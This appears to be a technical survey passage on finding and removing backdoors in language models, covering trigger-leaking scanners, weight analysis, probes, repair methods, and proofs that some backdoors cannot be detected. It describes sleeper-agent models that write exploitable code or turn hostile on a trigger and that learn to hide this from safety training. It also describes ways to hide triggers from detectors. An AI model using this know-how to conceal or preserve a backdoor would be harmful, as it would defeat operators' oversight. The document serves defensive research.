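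The results suggest a circuit with three phases. In layers 3 to 7, attention brings information about the trigger together at the last position in the text. Many attention heads contribute, and no single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays in the running vector through the middle layers, where no feed-forward layer adds to it. Finally, the feed-forward part of the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French tokens, and this step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

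The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell French from English by the running vector. These labelled the triggered text English through most of the middle layers and switched to French only close to the end. They conclude that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French, but this is less certain because the direction for French is itself unstable in the middle layers. Either way, a detector that looked for early signs of the payload would have missed this backdoor.

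The paper also calls the last position a bottleneck, because overwriting its running vector at any layer removed at least about 95% of the trigger's effect. This is partly expected, because a language model predicts the next token from this vector alone, and overwriting it can also spoil the model's ordinary output.

The most useful result for an investigator may be that the order of the trigger's words mattered little. Five of the six possible orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the tokens so that the words broke up, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. An investigator would therefore need to recover the words but could mostly ignore their order.

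This result covers one trigger in one model. The researchers also tried to analyse a second trigger, which switches the model to German, but the results were too noisy to interpret, probably because the model was trained on so little German.

### Making the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues used these traces to build a scanner that needs only the model's files. Many backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples and can repeat them, which lets the scanner avoid searching the whole vocabulary.

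The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model generates one, often repeating an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks tokens from the output distribution, to produce varied text. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model and the payload. The payload leaked less reliably. In Llama models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 68% of outputs and the payload in only 0.5%, so an investigator might see the trigger without seeing what it does.

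Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings and takes those from the largest group.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate $c$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

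$$\text{score}(c) = \gamma\,A(c) + \delta\,H(c) + \zeta\,D(c)$$

$A(c)$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and $H(c)$ is the average entropy of the output. $D(c)$ is based on the log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate, so it becomes very low when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. A real trigger should lower all three. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts, and small penalties raise the scores of candidates that just make the model stop or repeat one token. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

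The last step is to confirm that a candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour. To test for a fixed payload, the scanner puts the candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and reports a backdoor if the answers become much more alike. To test for insecure code, it runs a program that checks the model's code for known weaknesses, and reports a backdoor if the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable answers.

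#### How well the scanner works

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed payload (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models.

| Models with a fixed payload | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from a public hub | 2 | 2 |
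| Total | 41 | 36 |

In three of the five failures, the best-scoring candidate was part of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the largest group of leaked fragments did not include the trigger. Some of the successes were inexact. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the real trigger except a punctuation mark, yet it set off the payload every time.

The 41 models all have the same trigger and payload, and the researchers trained 39 of them on one dataset. Half of the examples in that dataset were poisoned, which gives a model far more opportunity to memorise the trigger than the few hundred poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested the approach on their own backdoor, with a trigger in about 5% of the examples, they found only weak signs of memorisation. That trigger was also semantic,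 so the model had no fixed phrase to repeat.

There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 25%. One clean model came close to the threshold.

The scanner detected five of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, but one detection is doubtful. In that case, the candidate trigger was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real one. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a near-variant because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, but the fragment might lead any model to write insecure code. The results for clean models cover only the similarity check, so they don't show whether it would.

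The scanner is supposed to work without knowledge of the payload, but the researchers used different scoring weights and a different final check for each payload. An investigator who doesn't know the payload would have to run several versions, and each would add some risk of a false alarm. A backdoor that changes the model's behaviour in a way that none of the checks measures would go unnoticed even if the scanner found the right phrase.

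### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method requires the suspect's base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. It starts by subtracting a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's, which gives a difference $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix.

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the matrices that receive that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Khilar measures this by applying the change to the token's vector:

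$$\sigma(k) = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

Here $x_k$ is the vector for token $k$ as it enters the layer. Khilar obtains it by running the trusted base model on the token after a few neutral openings. The average covers the matrices that take the running vector as input in one part of a layer, either attention or feed-forward. The method measures each part separately, at five layers between layer 0 and layer 8.

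Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens most. In two unrelated clean models, the measurements had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range in the clean models:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ is the token's average in comparisons between clean models, and $s(k)$ is its standard deviation. Suppose one token measures 5.0 in the suspect and averages 4.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Another measures only 2.0, but averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The raw measurement would put the 5.0 token first, although its $z$ is only 0.5. The other token has a $z$ of 10, so it is far more suspicious. In a small test, the method recovered the trigger in three of three models with this step and in none without it.

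Finally, the method takes each token's highest $z$ across all the places measured. It ignores punctuation and very short fragments, and outputs the token with the highest value.

That token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which has a rather different design. The 14 models contain six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained each phrase more than once. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before creating those phrases, so the result isn't due to tuning the method to find them. The decoy phrases in the training data make the result more convincing, since a method that only detected unusual openings would often have picked a decoy.

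#### A trace, but not the mechanism

The model doesn't need the weights with the strongest trace to respond to the trigger. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the attack success rate was still 0.97. Further tests suggested that several early layers can perform the same function. The trace is still evidence of what the fine-tuning data contained.

In another model, additional training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. An investigator therefore can't conclude from the weights alone that a backdoor works. To find out, they have to run the suspect model with the recovered trigger, preferably in an isolated environment.

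The method also recovers only one token of the trigger. If the trigger has four tokens and the investigator knows one of them and its position, about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ combinations remain for the other three. Khilar suggests trying obvious completions, which may work if the trigger is an ordinary phrase. The single token may not set off the payload by itself, because the models learned to answer honestly after decoys that shared a word with the trigger. A reasonable next step is to search for the token in the training data, if that data is available, or in text that Bullwinkel and colleagues' method makes the model leak.

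An investigator can also use the same measurements for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar's version of this test at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the comparison models. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed these false alarms. Such training differences matter in practice because an investigator rarely knows exactly how a supplier trained a model.

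All 14 models are small, and there are reasons to doubt the method would work as well on larger ones. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but was only slightly better than guessing at 7 billion. Khilar also quotes the 2026 final report of TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. According to the report, weight analysis is most effective when the model is small and the investigator has reference models to compare it with, and much less effective for large, complex models.

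### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Some methods score inputs by how the model processes them instead of trying to reconstruct the trigger. An investigator can use these scores to flag suspicious inputs, and may then find the trigger in a log of them.

#### Activation probes

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal vectors. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to write insecure code or insult the user when a certain cue appeared. To make a probe, the researchers gave a model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted one of the resulting internal vectors from the other to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its vector lay along that direction.

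The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. A probe made from a single question about whether the model was a helpful AI reached 99.3% without using any information about the trigger or the payload. On a model with no backdoor, a probe did not separate the same prompts.

The controls suggest that the probe works because triggered and untriggered prompts differ greatly in these models, rather than because it detects bad intentions. Probes built from questions about unrelated facts reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference was so large that many directions picked it up, which Anthropic notes may be a result of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. Probes can also fail, as in the Gaperon experiment, where classifiers trained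 on French text did not detect a signal that was about to produce French.

#### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues used to look for politically sensitive topics can also help find a trigger. They train the reference model to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The prompts don't contain the trigger, so the reference model never learns the backdoor.

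Prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models. But an investigator wouldn't have those prompts, so it matters more whether related prompts also stand out. One model's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out by about six standard deviations, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series stood out by almost three. An investigator who read the highest-ranked prompts could reasonably have guessed the trigger from these two clues.

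The method ranks 518 groups of prompts, and someone has to interpret the ranking. An investigator who examined the top 5% would have about 26 groups to read, even for a clean model. The researchers also wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, so the test was somewhat easier than a real search. The method is best suited to semantic triggers. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so prompts about ordinary subjects would not lead the investigator to it. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights.

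#### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues check whether a model uses the same internal machinery for a new input as it does for inputs that the investigator trusts. They change the weights slightly and at random, many times, and record the loss on each trusted example after every change. They do the same for the new input, treating the model's original answer as correct. If the same weights produce both answers, the losses tend to rise and fall together. The score is

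$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

where $z_i$ is a trusted example, $x$ is the new input, $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $w$ stands for the slightly changed weights. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for how the model handled the input.

The AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all their tests on language models with 2 billion and 8 billion weights. In the most informative test, the trigger was a short biography in the prompt that suggested, in any wording, that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution reached 0.98. A common detector that measures how unusual the internal vectors are reached only 0.55, although it had reached 0.94 on the same type of model when the trigger was a simple phrase. This supports Anthropic's caution about its probes, though Keenan and colleagues did not test them.

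In both the contextual and simple tests, the payload was a fixed hostile sentence, which is very different from a normal answer. The method might do worse on a subtle payload, such as a small flaw in code. It is also slow because it runs the model many times, and Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less computation. One option they mention is a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of harmless inputs, which would produce 50,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million harmless requests a day.

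### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the investigator has access to and whether they need the trigger itself.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumptions | Output | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues | A classifier and correctly labelled inputs | A small, fixed trigger that works on nearly every input; most labels have no backdoor | A candidate trigger and its label | Average score of 0.77 in 25 tests, where 0.5 means no effect |
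| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | The model memorised a fixed trigger; one of the checks fits the payload | Up to ten candidate triggers and a verdict | Found 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and 5 of 6 with insecure code; flagged 0 of 13 clean models |
| Weight reading by Khilar | The suspect's weights, its base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | Fine-tuning planted the backdoor; the trigger contains a word or a long enough piece of one | One token of the trigger | Correct in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
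| Probes by Anthropic | Internal vectors while the model runs | Triggered prompts differ along a simple direction | A score for each input | AUROC above 99% |
| Activation matching by Haselhorst and colleagues | Internal vectors, a similar public model and ordinary prompts | The test prompts include some related to the trigger | A ranking of prompts | Triggers stood out in all 8 backdoored models |
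| Functional attribution by Keenan and colleagues | The weights and a small set of trusted examples | The model handles the trusted examples normally | A score for each input | AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 on language models |

These results aren't directly comparable, because each team used its own models and backdoors. Finding one token of an unknown phrase is also much harder than telling triggered prompts from harmless ones when the test set contains plenty of both.

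For an investigator with a downloaded language model of unknown history, the leaked-text scanner is a sensible first choice because it requires only the model. If they also have the base model and can train clean versions of it, they can add Khilar's method, which doesn't rely on the model repeating its training data. If they suspect a semantic trigger, activation matching is more promising than either. Probes and functional attribution are more useful for a model already in use, because triggered inputs may eventually reach it.

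Attackers who know how these methods work can weaken them, and Khilar built attacks that hid the trigger from the weight reading without making the backdoor less effective.

Investigators need to test any candidate trigger on a reference model as well as the suspect, because a search can find an adversarial trigger that nobody planted. If no candidate works, a backdoor is less likely, but how much less depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%. If it would resemble the ones in Bullwinkel and colleagues' main test, of which the scanner missed 12%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3%. The same result is very weak evidence against a backdoor that has a semantic trigger or comes from a direct edit to the weights, because there may be no memorised phrase for the model to leak.

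## Removing a backdoor or bias and testing that it is gone

An operator who finds a backdoor or an induced bias in a model can replace the model with a trusted copy, restrict what it can do, repair it or train a new one. These options run roughly from least to most expensive, although restricting a model has ongoing costs for as long as people use it. In every case, the operator should keep an offline copy of the faulty model as evidence and for later tests, which require a model known to misbehave.

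### Choosing between the options

Replacing the model takes little more than a download if a trusted copy exists. This works well against an edit to the weights or a poisoned fine-tune, because the operator can return to a checkpoint from before the tampering and repeat any legitimate fine-tuning on data they have checked. It doesn't work against poisoned pretraining data if every available checkpoint comes from the poisoned run. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating weights like code, auditing them before deployment and monitoring updates afterwards. An operator who does this should know which version to go back to.

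Restricting the model makes sense when the harm would come from its actions. Zeng and colleagues point out that agents now run unattended for hours with privileged access to computers. If an agent can't reach the internet, a payload that downloads an attacker's script will fail, even if nobody finds the trigger. But restrictions won't stop a model from giving slanted answers, or from writing insecure code that someone later runs elsewhere. An operator who keeps the model can also monitor it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes monitoring with directions taken from the weights, which doesn't require examples of the attack.

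Repairing a model makes sense when no trusted copy has the same abilities and retraining would cost too much. Repair takes far less computing than retraining, but the operator then has to show that the backdoor or bias is gone.

Retraining is the most expensive option, though the developer may not have to start from scratch. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, restarting from a clean base model would take about a sixth of the full training time. The developer must find the poisoned data first, or the new model will learn the same behavior from it.

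### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known evidence that repair can fail is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic models of several sizes and tested whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. Another made the model express hatred of the user when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was deployed.

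The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They were most persistent in the largest models. They were also more persistent in models that the researchers had trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

Adversarial training had the most troubling result. The researchers found prompts that produced the hateful response without the trigger, and trained the models not to respond that way. The models soon stopped giving the hateful response to those prompts, but still gave it at least 99% of the time when they saw the real trigger. The training had made them better at distinguishing the real trigger from imitations. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen the hateful response disappear and concluded that the repair had worked.

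Training on text without a trigger barely affects what the model does after that trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, saw this in open models. They continued training backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean text, and the backdoors kept working. When they put a trigger followed by ordinary text into 1% of the examples, the same amount of training removed that trigger's backdoor. It is therefore worth recovering the trigger before attempting a repair.

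However, safety training does sometimes remove backdoors. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that responded to news from after the models' training data ended. Safety fine-tuning worked well against these but poorly against simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in their larger model. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining also survived clean post-training. These results suggest that an operator can't predict whether general safety training will remove a particular backdoor.

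### Fine-tuning, pruning and dilution

Clean fine-tuning trains the faulty model further on trusted examples. It removes the backdoor only if this training disturbs the weights that the backdoor depends on. Otherwise, the model may be highly accurate on clean inputs while the trigger still works.

Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that some of them exist only to respond to the trigger. Fine-pruning then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. The assumption fits the Lazarus attack well, since its rewritten neurons are nearly inactive on ordinary text. It fits less well if the backdoor uses neurons that the model also uses on clean inputs, as a TrojNN backdoor might. Pruning can leave the payload in place or delete neurons that the model needs for uncommon but legitimate requests.

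Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, instead dilute the backdoor by merging the faulty model with a clean one. They consider a customer who sends a base model and training data to an outside company and doesn't trust the model that comes back. The customer fine-tunes the original base model on less than 10% of the data, using a small add-on to save computing. They then merge the two sets of weights. The simplest way is a weighted average:

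$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

If the attacker changed a weight from 1 to 3, it is still 1 in the clean model, and $t$ is 0.5, the merged weight is 2. Halving the attacker's change may stop the backdoor from working, while behaviour that both models share should survive. Lethe normally uses a version of this average that follows an arc instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of the prompt's main words, which are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

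Lethe assumes that the base model is clean. If the backdoor was already in the base model, both models contain it and averaging them won't dilute it. An operator can check for this by testing the clean model with the trigger before merging.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2 on film review classification. MEMIT, a method related to ROME, edits many facts at once, and layerwise poisoning alters a model's early layers.

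| Attack | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 100% | 100% | 33.2% | 6.6% |
| BadEdit | 100% | 4.6% | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| ROME | 100% | 5.2% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 1.3% |
| Layerwise poisoning | 73.8% | 3.4% | 49.9% | 4.9% |

Lethe did well against all five attacks, and clean accuracy rose each time, though sometimes only slightly. Fine-tuning did about as well against four of them but had no effect on the Composite Backdoor Attack, whose trigger is a combination of several words. These results for Llama 2 are nearly the opposite of research cited by Chen and colleagues, in which fine-tuning struggled particularly with edited weights.

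Chen and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who created BadEdit. Both teams fine-tuned an edited GPT2-XL on clean film reviews. Li and colleagues found that the attack success rate stayed at 100%, while Chen and colleagues found that it fell from 98.4% to 1.5%. The results may differ because the teams trained for different lengths of time or changed the weights by different amounts at each step. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor just because it did so in a published test of the same attack.

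A rate of 6.6% is also not zero. If an agent encountered the trigger 100 times, it would produce the payload about seven times.

### Repairing a biased model

Das and colleagues tried two other repairs, CROW and CleanGen, on their biased models.

CROW fine-tunes a model so that its internal vectors change more smoothly from layer to layer. Its designers observed that clean inputs produce consistent changes between layers, whereas triggered inputs produce unusual jumps. One way to measure the jump into layer $\ell$ is

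$$1 - \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)$$

which is zero when the vectors before and after the layer point the same way. Fine-tuning can penalise large jumps while still training the model to predict ordinary text. CROW doesn't require the trigger or a second model, but it assumes that the planted behaviour causes such jumps. A slant on a whole topic may not. It also assumes that the model can do without the jumps that ordinary work requires, so a drop in general ability is a sign of trouble.

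CleanGen leaves the weights alone and checks each token as the model generates it. It compares the probabilities from the suspect model and a reference model:

$$s(y) = \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(y)}{p_{\text{reference}}(y)}$$

Suppose the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.95 and the reference model gives it 0.001. The ratio is 950, so CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. An ordinary token might have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5, so CleanGen would keep it. The method relies on the reference model not having the same backdoor or bias. It may also replace tokens that reflect specialist training that only the suspect model has had, so the operator should check answers in that speciality.

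CROW weakened many of the biases but left considerable negativity in models biased by Virtual Prompt Injection. It also overcorrected some models that Das and colleagues had trained to be positive, making them more negative than the unaltered model. CROW substantially lowered scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, especially for models biased through supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning.

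CleanGen brought the answers closer to those of the unaltered model and had little effect on MMLU scores. But the operator has to keep two language models in memory, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computational overhead. CleanGen also leaves the bias in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without CleanGen still gets the slanted answers.

The test favored CleanGen because the reference model was the original, from before the bias was planted. An operator who has that model could usually switch back to it. CleanGen is more useful when the suspect model has an ability that the reference lacks, but these experiments don't show how well CleanGen would preserve that ability.

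Across all the attacks, models with a stronger negative bias before repair tended to keep more of it afterwards, with a correlation of 0.71. This matters most if the developer is the attacker and has trained a strong bias into the model.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

Bouger and colleagues asked whether removing a known backdoor would also remove unknown ones. They tested six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. Each trigger was three unusual words.

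The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to ignore its trigger, then tested every trigger on 1,000 passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors barely affected the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their average success rate stayed near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

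The effect also held across stages of training. Gaperon's French and German backdoors date from pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added others later. Removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and feed-forward layer. They compared the removal of backdoor $i$ with the removal of backdoor $b$ by adding up the differences:

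$$D_{i,b} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\,\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)}\,\big|$$

Here $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change in part $\ell$ on prompts containing the trigger for $b$. When $D$ was small, removing $i$ usually suppressed $b$ as well. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the average correlation between $D$ and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95. Suppression often came suddenly once $D$ fell below a certain level. But calculating $D$ requires the trigger for $b$, so an operator can't use $D$ to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

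Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, which might also remove an attacker's backdoor. They acknowledge that the effect might depend on how similar the triggers they tested were. The models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a passage, which wouldn't help against a semantic trigger or an ordinary file path used as a trigger.

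Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, developed a similar repair. They train the suspect model on extra clean data and then make it unlearn that data, which they found also removes existing backdoors. They report an attack success rate of about 1% and clean accuracy of about 99%. The operator doesn't need the trigger or payload, but does need clean data to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

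A repair like this can remove things the developer wants to keep. Some developers plant a secret trigger that makes the model output a licence notice, to prove ownership. This watermark works like a backdoor, and Rachapudi and colleagues found that a standard unlearning method destroyed it. They designed a gentler method to preserve the watermark.

### Steering the model while it runs

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. At some layer, a program adds a fixed direction $v$ to the running vector:

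$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. If a backdoor moves the vector in one direction, pushing it the opposite way might switch the backdoor off.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which have been altered to rarely refuse requests. Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with that word in their names. An abliterated model's weights are expected to differ from the original's, so someone could hide a backdoor among the changes.

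The researchers built a direction from the six questions Anthropic had used in its probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No model family had a single setting that disabled every backdoor and left the models usable. Steering along a direction derived from the trigger worked better, but an operator usually wouldn't know the trigger.

Anthropic's probes distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, but a direction in a model's activations can reveal that a backdoor is active without being part of what makes it work.

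### A standard for "gone"

A repair can hide a behaviour without removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge and found that most seemed to hide it instead. Behavioural tests can show whether a backdoor still works under conditions that the operator specifies in advance, but not whether any trace of it remains in the weights.

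| Test | What to run | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | At least 1,000 different prompts with the trigger | The faulty model produces the payload, and the repaired model doesn't |
| Near variants | Parts of the trigger, new word orders and positions, paraphrases, other languages and styles | No payload above the reference model's normal rate |
| No trigger | Ordinary requests, including unusual but legitimate ones | No payload, and normal accuracy |
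| Written answers | Open-ended requests, with blind scoring | Quality close to that before the repair |
| Bias, if relevant | Matched prompts about the target and similar names | No remaining slant, and no new slant the other way |

Running the faulty model on the same prompts is an important control. If it doesn't produce the payload either, the test can't detect the fault, so a clean result from the repaired model is not evidence that the repair worked.

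The operator should test both the exact trigger and near variants. In *Sleeper Agents*, imitations of the trigger stopped working while the real one still worked. A repair that teaches the model to ignore one exact phrase can have the opposite result, disabling that phrase while its variants still work. The semantic trigger described in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* is heavy Gen Z slang, so a tester would have to vary the amount and type of slang, not just a few words.

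The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* objects to judging removal by a strict attack success rate. If the payload is a fixed sentence and the repaired model produces it with one word changed, a search for the exact sentence will count the repair as successful. Bouger and colleagues looked for exact sentences in the first 25 tokens of each output, which is reasonable for comparing methods but too narrow for deciding whether to deploy a model. Before deployment, someone should read a sample of complete answers.

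Multiple-choice tests are not enough to measure the damage from a repair. Harabor and colleagues found that such tests can miss the harm steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right option but write repetitive or confused paragraphs.

The operator should repeat the tests after any further training, compression or merging, because these change the weights that the tests covered.

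#### How much 1,000 clean runs can show

Suppose the repaired model produces the payload with probability $p$ each time it meets the trigger. The chance of seeing no payload in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 trials produce no payload, the limit is about 0.3%. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that occasionally outputs a strange sentence, but not for an agent that could delete a company's files. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials with no payload. If the payload appears once in 1,000 trials, the limit rises to about 0.47%, and the operator has direct evidence that the backdoor still works.

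This test can miss weak backdoors. A backdoor that works in 0.07% of attempts, like the weakest rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues measured, has about a 50% chance of producing no payload in 1,000 trials.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. As in a test for bias, the prompts should all be different, because the backdoor may work only in some contexts. If the scorer misses one payload in five, the limit rises from 0.3% to nearly 0.4%. If the operator divides 1,000 trials equally among 20 variants of the trigger, each variant gets only 50, so the limit for each is about 6%.

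Some payloads, such as insecure code or criticism of a company, also appear in the output of unaltered models, so the operator can't expect a repaired model to produce none. The operator has to compare the repaired model's rate with that of a trusted model, using enough prompts to detect a difference that matters.

The limit applies only to the triggers in the test. If an attacker planted a second backdoor with an unrelated trigger, even a million clean runs with the first trigger would reveal almost nothing about the second backdoor. Searching for it may not help much. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of methods and found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself.

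## What inspection can and cannot prove

When a search for a backdoor finds nothing, the model may be clean or the method may be too weak. Some researchers have proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every practical test, and others have proved that certain attackers can't. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender has to find out.

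Most of the proofs concern efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. They also depend on unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

### A backdoor that needs a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing the details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell this service to applicants.

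The company can hide the backdoor using digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce valid signatures, but anyone can check them with the matching public key. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It gives the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is valid and its normal answer otherwise.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, because finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature. The proof covers every kind of classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Finding a triggered input in a log wouldn't help an investigator produce another, because each signature fits only one message.

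This is black-box undetectability, where the tester can only send inputs to the model and look at its outputs. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, which the researchers made no attempt to hide. Finding it would be a good reason to reject the model but wouldn't reveal a trigger, because the weights contain only the public key.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. An operator would probably notice this, because legitimate fine-tuning would also have no effect. But most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training even without this rewriting.

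### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines it to mean that no efficient test can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones, even with access to their full architecture and weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple types of network. Both have one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random numbers that training never changes. The hidden layer applies a cosine in one type and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, in the other. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them so that they still look random.

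Detecting the pattern in the cosine networks would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. For the ReLU networks, it would require solving Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random-looking data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

The bank in the example could therefore check the training data and the code and still receive a backdoored model. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company used them, but producing that proof takes considerably more computing than training the model.

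A hidden backdoor doesn't always give the attacker an advantage over everyone else. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs for the cosine network than the backdoor provides.

#### Pretrained image models

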